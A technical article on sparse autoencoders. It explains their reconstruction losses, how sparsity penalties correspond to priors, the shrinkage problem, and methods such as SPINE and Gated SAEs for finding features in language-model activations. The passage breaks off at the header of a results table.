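# Sparse, k-Sparse and Disentangling Autoencoders: Their Losses, Their Priors and Their Use in Finding Features in Neural Networks

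## Autoencoders, sparse codes and features inside neural networks

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate description called the code. An encoder turns the input x, a list of d numbers, into a code z, a list of m numbers, and a decoder turns z into an estimate x̂ of x. Each entry of the code is called a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over many inputs. The data need no labels, because each input is its own target. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), only a few latents are non-zero for any one input. The idea goes back to work on vision in the 1990s, and researchers now train SAEs on the internal activity of language models to find out what those models represent.

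People train autoencoders for the code rather than the reconstruction, hoping that the code describes the data in better terms than the raw numbers do. In the classic design, the code's dimension m is smaller than the input's dimension d, so the encoder cannot keep everything. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best they can do is keep the subspace in which the data vary most, which is the same one that principal component analysis (PCA) finds.

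SAEs usually have more latents than input dimensions, sometimes hundreds of times more. Without a further restriction on the code, they can simply copy the input. For example, suppose the input has d dimensions and the autoencoder has 2d latents with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each input entry, one latent can hold the positive part and another the negative part, and the decoder can subtract the second from the first. The error is then zero on every input, including random noise. *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* (Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues, 2007) states the general requirement in terms of energy, which for an autoencoder can be the reconstruction error. Energy should be low for points that resemble the training data and higher everywhere else. An autoencoder that copies every input perfectly has low energy everywhere,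 so it has learned nothing about the data.

### Codes as sparse sums of directions

Most of the methods start from a simple model of how the data arise:

x = Dz + noise

Here D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is a direction in the input space, and the corresponding latent gives the amount of that direction present. The set of columns is the dictionary. A linear decoder has this form. When m exceeds d, there are more unknowns than equations, so many codes produce the same x.

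Three directions in a plane are enough for different codes to give the same reconstruction. The unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2) lie at 120 degrees to one another and sum to zero, so adding the same amount c to all three latents leaves x unchanged. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (1+c, c, c) both give the point (1, 0), so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. A preference for sparse codes selects (1, 0, 0), which has one non-zero latent, because every other choice of c gives at least two. The sum of absolute values, |1+c| + 2|c|, is also smallest at c = 0.

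*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses these same vectors to represent colours in two dimensions, with one direction each for red, green and blue. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), land on the same point. If at most two of the primaries may be present, in non-negative amounts, then the smallest of the three latents must be zero. This leaves only one possible c, so the point determines the colour. The rule excludes salmon and white, which need all three primaries. A decomposition that follows it will decode salmon as dark red and still reconstruct the point perfectly. A low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a sparse code is correct, because the code also depends on the assumption that the data were sparse.

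### Why neural networks might need such a decomposition

Each layer of a neural network responds to an input with a vector of activations, one number per neuron. A feature is a property that the network represents, and many neurons do not stand for a single feature. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in its own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

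The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with d. Because the directions overlap, activity along one looks like slight activity along its neighbours, an effect called interference.

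The three vectors in the plane are far from perpendicular, but they show how a network could store features in overlapping directions as long as few are active together. For x = (1, 0), the dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negatives to zero and returns the code (1, 0, 0) exactly. If red and green are both present in amount 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the correct two latents are active but at half their proper size. If all three features are present in amount 1, x is zero and none of them can be recovered.

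Elhage and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

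Some direct evidence supports the model's assumption that activations add. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave a vision network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of the two together. The sum of the activations for the separate pictures was close to the activations for the joint picture. Ten further examples showed the same effect relative to a baseline, and adding the raw pixels did not produce it. These results do not establish how many directions there are or whether they are used sparsely.

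Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition either, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either of two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training a language model to have sparse activations would not make its neurons monosemantic, and turned to decomposing the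 activations of an ordinary model after training.

### Training an SAE on activations

To find features in a language model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the activations of one layer as its data x. The language model stays fixed throughout. The SAE is a separate and much simpler network, and it receives only these activations, not the text or the model's output.

Bricken and colleagues worked on a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with a single layer and 512 neurons. They ran it on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and recorded the 512 activations at each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. From each passage they kept 250 of these vectors, ten billion in all, and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many different texts. The SAE trained on just over eight billion, using each vector once. With W for the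 encoder's weights, a for its biases and b for an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, the whole network is

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the latents' absolute values and the weight λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The columns of D must keep unit length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent and double every column, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half. The dictionaries in these experiments ranged from 512 latents to 131,072.

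After training, researchers treat each column of D as a candidate feature direction. A column's 512 numbers are hard to interpret directly, so they look at the passages in which its latent is most active and guess what those passages have in common. They test the guess by subtracting the latent's contribution (its value times its column) from the activations, running the rest of the language model, and checking which predictions change. The SAE's training did not use those predictions, so a change that fits the guess is independent evidence for it.

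One latent in the Bricken study appeared to respond to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most closely correlated neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so a neuron-by-neuron search would have missed the feature. But the latent did not fire on some instances of the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired instead. The model's own Arabic feature, whatever it is, does not match one latent neatly, which is the reason to distinguish "latent" from "feature", though much of the literature uses "feature" for both.

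People interpret the decoder's columns rather than the encoder's rows because a column of D rebuilds a feature's contribution, whereas a row of W has to detect the feature amid interference from similar ones. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, expected the two directions to coincide and forced them to be equal, which also halves the memory an SAE needs. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that the encoder rows of similar latents tilted away from each other, which reduced interference. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's row and its column (identical directions would score 1).

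The method does not depend on a particular layer. Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, in two small open models of the Pythia family. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders with up to 34 million latents to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance. Inspecting the latents cannot explain the remaining variance, because they do not capture it.

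### What the different autoencoders restrict

The L1 penalty restricts the total amount of latent activity. An input that needs many latents can still use them, but with a larger penalty, so the number of active latents varies from one input to the next. Because the penalty grows with the value of each latent, it also makes the values of active latents too small.

A k-sparse autoencoder limits the number of active latents by keeping the k largest and setting the others to zero. It does not penalize the sizes of the active latents, but it uses the same k for simple and complicated inputs.

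Variational autoencoders restrict the distribution of codes. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training penalises that distribution's KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, from a prior chosen in advance. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) describes the original version, in which both distributions are Gaussian and the KL term serves as a regulariser alongside an ordinary reconstruction term. A Gaussian prior does not push latents to be exactly zero. Disentangling autoencoders build on this design and aim to make each latent track one factor of variation, an independent cause of differences in the data such as an object's position or colour.

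### Line of descent

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted a sparse code to natural images. The directions they learned were localised, oriented and selective for structure at a particular scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Neither method had an encoder, so finding the code for an image meant solving an optimisation problem for that image. Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, added an encoder. Their training alternated between finding the best code for an input, with a penalty for distance from the encoder's output, and adjusting the encoder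 and decoder to suit that code.

Two of the designs above date from December 2013. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) tested what sparsity achieves without the sampling steps and special penalties that usually accompanied it. Its autoencoder used a linear encoder, kept only the k highest activities, and gave better classification results on two image datasets, MNIST and NORB, than several popular alternatives. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues multiplied its KL term by an adjustable weight, β, and the resulting β-VAE became the reference point for work on disentangling.

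Researchers were applying sparse codes to the internal representations of language systems before the recent publicity. Klindt and colleagues list a series of papers on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in such systems. In one of these, from 2015, Faruqui and colleagues asked human judges to spot the odd word out in a group. The judges succeeded 57% of the time with the raw vectors and 71% with sparse ones. Subramanian and colleagues applied a k-sparse autoencoder to word embeddings in 2017, and Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the language model BERT in 2021.

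Current work on sparse autoencoders began with research on superposition. Shortly after *Toy Models* appeared, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated synthetic activations from known directions and were slightly surprised to find that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those directions. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the synthetic case that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published larger studies in the autumn of 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to production models in 2024. OpenAI's version dropped the L1 penalty and went back to keeping the k largest activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes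 this version and its many successors.

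## How a sparsity penalty expresses a prior

The SAE loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents, weighted by λ. Probability theory gives one account of where the two terms come from and what λ measures. Under the model x = Dz + noise, finding the most probable code z given x, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, means minimising a loss of the same form. Olshausen (1996) worked this out in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* for the algorithm that he and Field had applied to images, and credited Harpur and Prager with the underlying observation.

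### The derivation

Suppose the entries of the noise are independent Gaussian variables with variance σ². The density of an input x, given the code z, is then

p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

where ∝ means equality up to a constant factor. The prior p(z) is the distribution of codes before anyone sees the input. If the latents are independent and share one distribution, with a function S for its shape and a number β for its sharpness, then

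p(z) ∝ exp(−β Σ S(zᵢ))

By Bayes' rule, p(z | x) is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + β Σ S(zᵢ) + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² does not move the minimum, and leaves

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ), with λ = 2σ²β

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, and the penalty comes from the prior. The weight λ is large when the data are noisy or when the prior concentrates near zero. In both cases, a large input is weaker evidence for a large latent.

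A Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−β|z|), gives the L1 penalty. ReLU latents cannot be negative, so their matching prior is the exponential distribution, the one-sided version of the Laplace. A Gaussian prior gives a penalty on z², usually called L2. A Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + z²), gives the penalty log(1 + z²). The Cauchy has much heavier tails than the other distributions, so very large values are less rare.

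The L0 penalty, which counts non-zero latents, needs a prior with a spike at zero. Each latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise comes from a broad, flat distribution, the slab, with constant density s. Every non-zero latent then adds log((1 − p)/(ps)) to the negative log prior, whatever its value. This derivation is not quite rigorous, because zero is the only value with positive probability, so the most probable code would always be zero. Treating the slab's density as a probability avoids that, but makes λ depend on the units of z. Olshausen and Millman, in *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, used a narrow Gaussian instead of a spike, which gives an ordinary density but no exact zeros.

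A k-sparse autoencoder corresponds to a prior that gives equal density to every code with at most k non-zero latents and rules out all others. The negative logarithm of this prior is constant within the limit and infinite outside it, so it acts as a hard limit on the number of non-zero latents. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes such constraints as a second term in the prior, so its Bayesian account of SAEs covers these designs as well as the L1 version.

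An SAE's encoder predicts the code in one pass instead of solving the minimisation for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes SAE training as amortised MAP inference, and notes that the encoder's code may be worse than the best one.

### What each penalty does to a single latent

The differences are easiest to see with a one-dimensional input x, one latent z and a decoder weight of 1. The loss is then (x − z)² plus λ times the penalty, with λ = 0.4.

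With the L1 penalty and a positive z, the slope of the loss is 2(z − x) + 0.4, which is zero at z = x − 0.2. An input of 1.0 gives 0.8, and 0.3 gives 0.1. For inputs between 0 and 0.2, the formula gives a negative number, so the best choice is zero. For a non-negative latent, the solution is therefore ReLU(x − 0.2), which a ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.2 computes exactly in this simple case.

With L2, the slope of the loss is 2(z − x) + 0.8z, and setting it to zero gives z = x/1.4. The inputs 1.0 and 0.3 become about 0.71 and 0.21. With L0, the only two candidates are z = x, with a loss of 0.4, and z = 0, with a loss of x². The input 1.0 stays at 1.0 because 0.4 is less than 1, while 0.3 goes to zero because 0.09 is less than 0.4.

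| Prior on a latent | Penalty | Code for x = 1.0 | Code for x = 0.3 | Inputs that give exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | z² (L2) | 0.71 | 0.21 | only 0 |
| Laplace | absolute value of z (L1) | 0.8 | 0.1 | up to 0.2 in size |
| Cauchy | log(1 + z²) | 0.80 | 0.22 | only 0 |
| Spike at zero, broad slab | 1 if z is non-zero (L0) | 1.0 | 0 | up to 0.63 in size |
| At most k non-zero latents | none up to k, infinite beyond | 1.0 (k = 1) | 0.3 (k = 1) | depends on the other latents |

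Shrinkage is the systematic underestimation of active latents caused by a penalty on their size. L0 causes no shrinkage, while L1 subtracts 0.2 from every active latent, which is a fifth of an input of 1 and two thirds of an input of 0.3. L2 removes 29% from each. The Cauchy penalty flattens out at large values, so it barely shrinks them. An input of 10 becomes 9.96, compared with 9.8 under L1 and 7.1 under L2.

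Under the MAP reading, shrinkage is a sensible correction if the prior is right. Suppose the noise variance is 0.1 and the latents have a Laplace distribution with an average size of 0.5, which makes λ equal to 0.4. An observed value of 1.0 is then more likely to be a latent of 0.8 plus noise of 0.2 than a latent of 1.0 without noise. If the real latents are typically much larger than the prior assumes, subtracting 0.2 biases the estimates toward zero, and several later training methods were designed mainly to avoid this bias.

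A penalty produces exact zeros only if it has a kink or a jump at zero. The slope of the L1 term changes abruptly there from −0.4 to +0.4, so a small input leaves the latent at zero. The penalties z² and log(1 + z²) are both flat at zero, so they barely penalise a tiny non-zero latent. A logarithmic penalty can also have a kink, as log(|z| + ε) does, where ε is a small constant. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, list it among the usual substitutes for L0. It is steep near zero and shallow far from it, so it removes small latents and shrinks large ones very little. However, penalties closer to L0 tend to create more local minima in which training can get stuck.

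### The scale loophole

If an SAE's decoder columns can grow freely, training can bring the L1 penalty close to zero without making any latent zero, by shrinking the latents and enlarging the columns to match. Lu and colleagues point out that the log penalty has the same defect. L0 and the fixed-k constraint avoid it because this rescaling does not change the number of non-zero latents.

The loophole comes from the way the dictionary is learned. In principle, fitting D means maximising the probability of the data averaged over all possible codes:

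p(x | D) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Dictionaries with very long columns score badly on this measure because the prior fixes the typical size of the latents, so they would mostly generate inputs far larger than the real ones. But the integral is intractable for large codes, and Olshausen and Field's algorithm in effect replaces it with the integrand's value at the single best code, which removes the penalty on long columns. Olshausen showed that a less drastic approximation, in which each latent has a variance as well as a mean, keeps a penalty. It adds to the loss the sum of each variance times the squared length of its column, which limits the columns' growth. Without that term he had to control the column lengths separately, which he called "rather ad hoc by comparison".

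The same shortcut makes it hard to learn λ from the data. A completely flat prior allows perfect reconstruction of every input, so learning β may push it towards zero. In practice, researchers choose λ by hand.

Several methods prevent an autoencoder from lowering the sparsity penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its decoder columns. Bricken and colleagues fixed every column at unit length. Another method adds a penalty on the squared decoder weights, so the longer columns needed to offset smaller latents increase the loss. A third penalises each latent's value times the length of its column, a product that rescaling does not change. Lu and colleagues remark that norm constraints and top-k selection replace one hyperparameter with another.

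### Penalties that learn from image patches

Olshausen and Field chose penalties that, among codes with the same sum of squares, are lower for codes with fewer non-zero latents. They tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²). For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a sum of squares of 1, but the first has a lower penalty under all three functions: 1 against 1.41 for |z|, 0.69 against 0.81 for log(1 + z²), and −1.37 against −1.21 for −exp(−z²). An L2 penalty is 1 for both codes, so it doesn't favour the sparser one.

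The three penalties gave qualitatively similar results. Olshausen and Field mentioned the Bayesian interpretation for the log penalty, which they identified with a Cauchy prior. The penalty −exp(−z²) matches no proper prior because it levels off for large z, so the corresponding density would stay above a positive constant and could not integrate to one.

They first tested the algorithm on artificial images with known components: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping localised wave patterns called Gabor functions. In the pixel images, each pixel's value came from a Laplace distribution, but the penalty was −exp(−z²). The algorithm still recovered the components, and the other penalties gave the same results. The penalty evidently did not need to match the data exactly here.

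For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. They filtered the photographs first, because squared error otherwise gives too much weight to coarse structure. The dictionary had 192 columns, which started at random values, and the penalty was log(1 + z²). For each patch, an optimiser found the code and stopped once the loss changed by less than 1%. The algorithm updated the columns after every 100 patches, and they settled after about 400,000. It also continually adjusted the length of each column so that all latents had equal variance, because longer columns and smaller latents would otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

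The resulting small, oriented patterns had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. For simple cells, the bandwidth is about 1.5 octaves and the ratio about 2. Principal component analysis instead produced components that spread across the whole patch. Images with the same spatial frequencies but scrambled phases yielded components that looked identical, so the components reflected pairwise correlations between pixels and none of the edges in the scenes.

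As a control, Olshausen and Field also computed codes with the initial random columns, using the same penalty. The kurtosis of those latents, which is high for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, was already 7.0. It rose to 20 after training, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Some of the sparsity came from the penalty and would have appeared with any dictionary, but the increase shows that the learned columns suit natural images.

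When a code's columns overlap, sparsity leaves only the columns needed for a given image, so the code is not a linear function of the input, although the decoder is linear. Olshausen and Field pointed this out in 1997 and offered it as a possible explanation for the weak non-linearities that physiologists had found in simple cells. An L2 penalty would not have this effect, because its solution is linear in x, as x/1.4 was above.

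### Does the penalty describe the data?

The latents need not have a Laplace distribution for an L1 penalty to work. The MAP estimate is only one way to estimate the code from an input x. Another is the posterior mean, the average of all codes weighted by their probability given x, which has the smallest expected squared error. In *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, Gribonval (2011) proved that, with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under *any* prior also minimises squared error plus some penalty, which is generally not the negative logarithm of that prior.

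A latent that is always either 1 or −1, with equal probability, shows how far apart the two can be. With noise of variance 1, the posterior mean is tanh(x), which lies strictly between −1 and 1. The same estimate minimises (x − z)² plus the penalty

(1 + z) log(1 + z) + (1 − z) log(1 − z) − z²

This penalty, read as a prior, implies a nearly flat distribution between −1 and 1 that peaks at zero, a value the latent never takes.

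A second objection concerns the Laplace distribution itself, which does not generate sparse codes. A draw from it is never exactly zero, so every latent would be active on every input. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, asked whether such draws are at least close to sparse. They derived the share of the sum of squares that remains after removing the largest fraction κ of a long list of independent Laplace draws:

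1 − κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ))

Under a Laplace prior with κ = 0.1, the largest tenth of the latents by magnitude holds only about 60% of the expected total squared magnitude, and the rest hold about 40%. Under a Gaussian prior the largest tenth holds 44%, which is not very different.

They then tried to recover Laplace-distributed unknowns from a smaller number of random linear measurements. In the terms used here, the unknowns are latents, the measurements are the entries of x, and D is a random matrix. When there are fewer than about 15% as many measurements as unknowns, ordinary least squares, which returns a dense code, is more accurate than any sparse estimate, even one from an "oracle" that knows in advance which latents are largest. This is true even though least squares is the MAP estimate for a Gaussian prior rather than a Laplace one. Neither method is accurate in this range.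 Least squares misses at least 85% of the sum of squares, and the oracle needs at least 70% as many measurements as unknowns to get its error down to 10%.

SAEs often fall below that 15% threshold. The ratio of neurons to latents in Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary was 0.4%. The theorem assumes a random dictionary and no noise, so its thresholds do not apply exactly to a trained SAE. But if feature strengths were independent Laplace variables, we would have little reason to expect a sparse method to recover them at such low ratios.

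Gribonval and colleagues attribute the success of L1 to two separate facts. The penalty's kink at zero makes the estimates sparse, and the data are often nearly sparse whatever the penalty. Whether data are nearly sparse depends mainly on the tails of their distribution. If the variance is infinite, a few huge values dominate the sum of squares, and L1 recovers long lists of unknowns almost perfectly when the number of measurements is any fixed fraction of the number of unknowns. The Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, so its draws are nearly sparse even though its MAP estimates contain no exact zeros. Draws from the Laplace distribution are not nearly sparse, although its MAP estimates can contain exact zeros.

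Natural images seem to resemble the heavy-tailed case. Gribonval and colleagues took patches from a standard image collection, at sizes from 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 pixels, and sorted their wavelet coefficients by magnitude. A distribution with infinite variance matched the sorted values well. A lighter-tailed one, fitted to the histogram of the smallest patches, matched the many small coefficients at every size but fit the overall decay increasingly poorly at higher resolutions. A distribution can therefore fit the histogram well and still be wrong about sparsity, because the few large values matter most but have little effect on the histogram's shape.

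The MAP reading is still valid as a description of the method. The zeros, the shrinkage and the scale loophole follow from the loss, whatever distribution the data have. But the loss does not imply that training an SAE assumes Laplace-distributed features, or that low reconstruction error confirms such a distribution.

Reading the penalty as a prior also helps identify what a loss leaves out. The usual penalty adds a separate term for each latent and each input, so it is no lower when latents that plausibly occur together are active together, or when a code fits its neighbours. Lubana and colleagues and Mencattini and colleagues criticise SAEs for treating tokens and image patches as independent, and this criticism does not depend on the prior being Laplace. In 1996, Olshausen had already proposed a prior with terms for pairs or larger groups of latents, for images whose components no linear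 code can make independent.

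## Penalties on activity: target rates, L1 and learned thresholds

The L1 and L0 penalties are computed separately for each input and then summed. An older kind of penalty depends instead on each latent's average activity over the whole dataset. *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2007) applied one to restricted Boltzmann machines, probabilistic networks in which a layer of on-off hidden units represents the data. For each hidden unit, it penalised the squared difference between the unit's average activation and a low target, 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second.

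The network was trained on patches of natural images, and its second layer was compared with recordings from V2, an area of the macaque visual cortex. About 22% of the recorded neurons responded most strongly to two edges that met at an angle of 60 to 120 degrees. So did 17% of the units trained with the penalty, but only 2% of those trained without it.

### Target rates

Ng, in the 2011 lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*, gave autoencoders a similar penalty. The latents there take values between 0 and 1. With ρ for the target and ρ̂ⱼ for the average value of latent j over the training set, the penalty is

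λ Σⱼ [ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

Each term is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are ρ and ρ̂ⱼ. With a target of 0.05, a latent that averages 0.20 adds 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80), or about 0.094 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the penalty. A latent that averages 0.01 adds 0.041 nats, and this amount grows without limit as the average approaches zero. The penalty therefore pushes rarely active latents to be active more often, which L1 never does.

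The averages make training awkward. To compute them, Ng's procedure runs the encoder on the entire training set before each update. Lee and colleagues used small batches instead, which give biased gradients for this penalty. To limit the error, they used the penalty to update only the hidden units' biases, which directly control how often the units are on.

The penalty also does not determine which inputs should activate a latent. For the latent with an average activation of 0.20, it adds the same amount to the error signal on every input, λ(−0.05/0.20 + 0.95/0.80) or about 0.94λ, which is then multiplied by the slope of the activation function.

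The penalty can therefore produce lifetime sparsity without population sparsity. Suppose the dataset has 100 inputs and the target is 0.05. If every latent is 1 on the same five inputs and 0 on the other 95, every average is exactly 0.05 and the penalty is zero. Each latent is active on only five inputs, but each of those inputs activates every latent. The reconstruction error discourages this extreme case, because the other 95 inputs would all have the same code and so the same reconstruction. The penalty doesn't guarantee lifetime sparsity either, since a latent that equals 0.05 on every input also meets the target.

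### SPINE

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, added a second penalty to rule out such intermediate values. Their autoencoder converted 300-dimensional word embeddings from two standard systems, GloVe and word2vec, into codes of 1,000 latents. They called it a k-sparse autoencoder, but it has no rule that keeps k latents and relies on penalties alone. Its activation function is a ReLU capped at 1, and its loss has three terms:

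- the squared reconstruction error, averaged over words
- λ₁ Σⱼ max(0, ρ̂ⱼ − ρ)², which penalises a latent only if its average exceeds the target
- λ₂ Σⱼ zⱼ(1 − zⱼ), averaged over words, which is zero if every latent is either 0 or 1

A latent that equals 0.15 on every word meets the target of 0.15, but the third term penalizes it by 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, per word. A latent that equals 1 on 15% of the words and 0 on the rest also meets the target and incurs no penalty. As a prior, the third term makes the density highest at 0 and 1, so it suits properties that are either present or absent better than ones that vary in degree. Adding it made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error. Population sparsity is still not guaranteed, because latents that all equal 1 on the same few words incur neither penalty.

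To test whether people could interpret the latents, Subramanian and colleagues took the four words with the highest values on a latent and added an intruder, a word with a low value on that latent and a high value on another. Three crowd workers tried to pick out the intruder, and the majority answer counted. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For GloVe, workers found the intruder 23% of the time with the original dimensions, 28% with the earlier sparse coding method of Faruqui and colleagues, and 68% with SPINE's latents. For word2vec, the corresponding figures were 26%, 42% and 75%.

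The comparison with the earlier method favours SPINE somewhat. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic coherence measure that correlates with human judgement, but ran the other method with its recommended settings, which were meant for a word-similarity task. Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors had scored much higher in the original intrusion test, so scores from different set-ups are not comparable. SPINE's codes also lost some information from the original vectors. On a standard word-similarity test, the correlation with human ratings fell from 66.8% to 64.8% for GloVe and from 68.4% to 62.8% for word2vec, although accuracy on question classification rose for both.

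### L1 and its two jobs

Subramanian and colleagues also tried L1 in place of their two penalties. To produce equally coherent latents, it needed a weight so large that reconstruction suffered. They pointed out that the L1 penalty doesn't depend on how activity is spread over the latents. For example, if one of two binary latents is always 0 and the other is always 1, the penalty is the same as if they alternated, although latents that never change carry no information about the input.

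The SAEs of 2023 nevertheless used L1. A practical advantage of L1 is that its gradient needs no averages over the dataset, so training can go through billions of activations in small batches. L1 also needs some control over the lengths of the decoder columns. Researchers at Anthropic later suggested limiting each length to at most one instead of fixing it at one, which makes it easier to tell useful columns from useless ones. They then proposed weighting each latent in the penalty by the length of its column.

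None of these constraints removes shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the fact that an SAE's encoder both detects which latents should be active and estimates their values. Detection needs a sparsity penalty, but in estimation the penalty only adds bias.

They illustrated the conflict with a feature that is present half the time. When it is absent, the input's projection onto the encoder direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 because of interference from other features. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A ReLU latent with its threshold at 0 gets the sizes right, but it is active on half of the inputs that lack the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces that share to 16%. However, a ReLU outputs only the amount by which the projection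 exceeds the threshold, so a projection of 2 now gives a value of 1. Doubling the output corrects the typical value but exaggerates the differences, so that 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. A latent that becomes active at 1 and then outputs the projection itself avoids both problems.

### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE gives each job its own path through the encoder. The first path decides which latents are active:

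g = W_gate(x − b) + a_gate

A latent is active if its entry in g is positive. The second path supplies the values of the active latents:

s = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + a_mag)

Each row of W_mag is the corresponding row of W_gate times a learned positive factor, so the two paths use the same directions. As a result, the design adds only two parameters per latent, and the encoder is equivalent to one that passes a value unchanged above a threshold and outputs zero below it. In the example, a gate bias of −1 and a magnitude bias of 0 give the desired latent.

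The gate's on-off decision is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore trained the gate through the positive part of g:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is the reconstruction that the decoder would give if ReLU(g) were the code. The L1 penalty makes the gate open rarely, and the third term makes it open for latents that help reconstruct x. L1 still shrinks ReLU(g), but the SAE's actual output uses the values in s, which are not penalized. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken values do not affect the dictionary. Unfreezing this copy reduced performance.

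Training a Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much computation, so they compared it with L1 SAEs that had 50% more latents. The models were a one-layer transformer, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. To measure the quality of a reconstruction, they inserted it into the language model in place of the original activations and measured the loss on next-token prediction. These are three of the 2024 results for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where the loss with the original activations is 2.543:

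| SAE | Latents | Active per token | Language model's loss | Loss recovered | Scale of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
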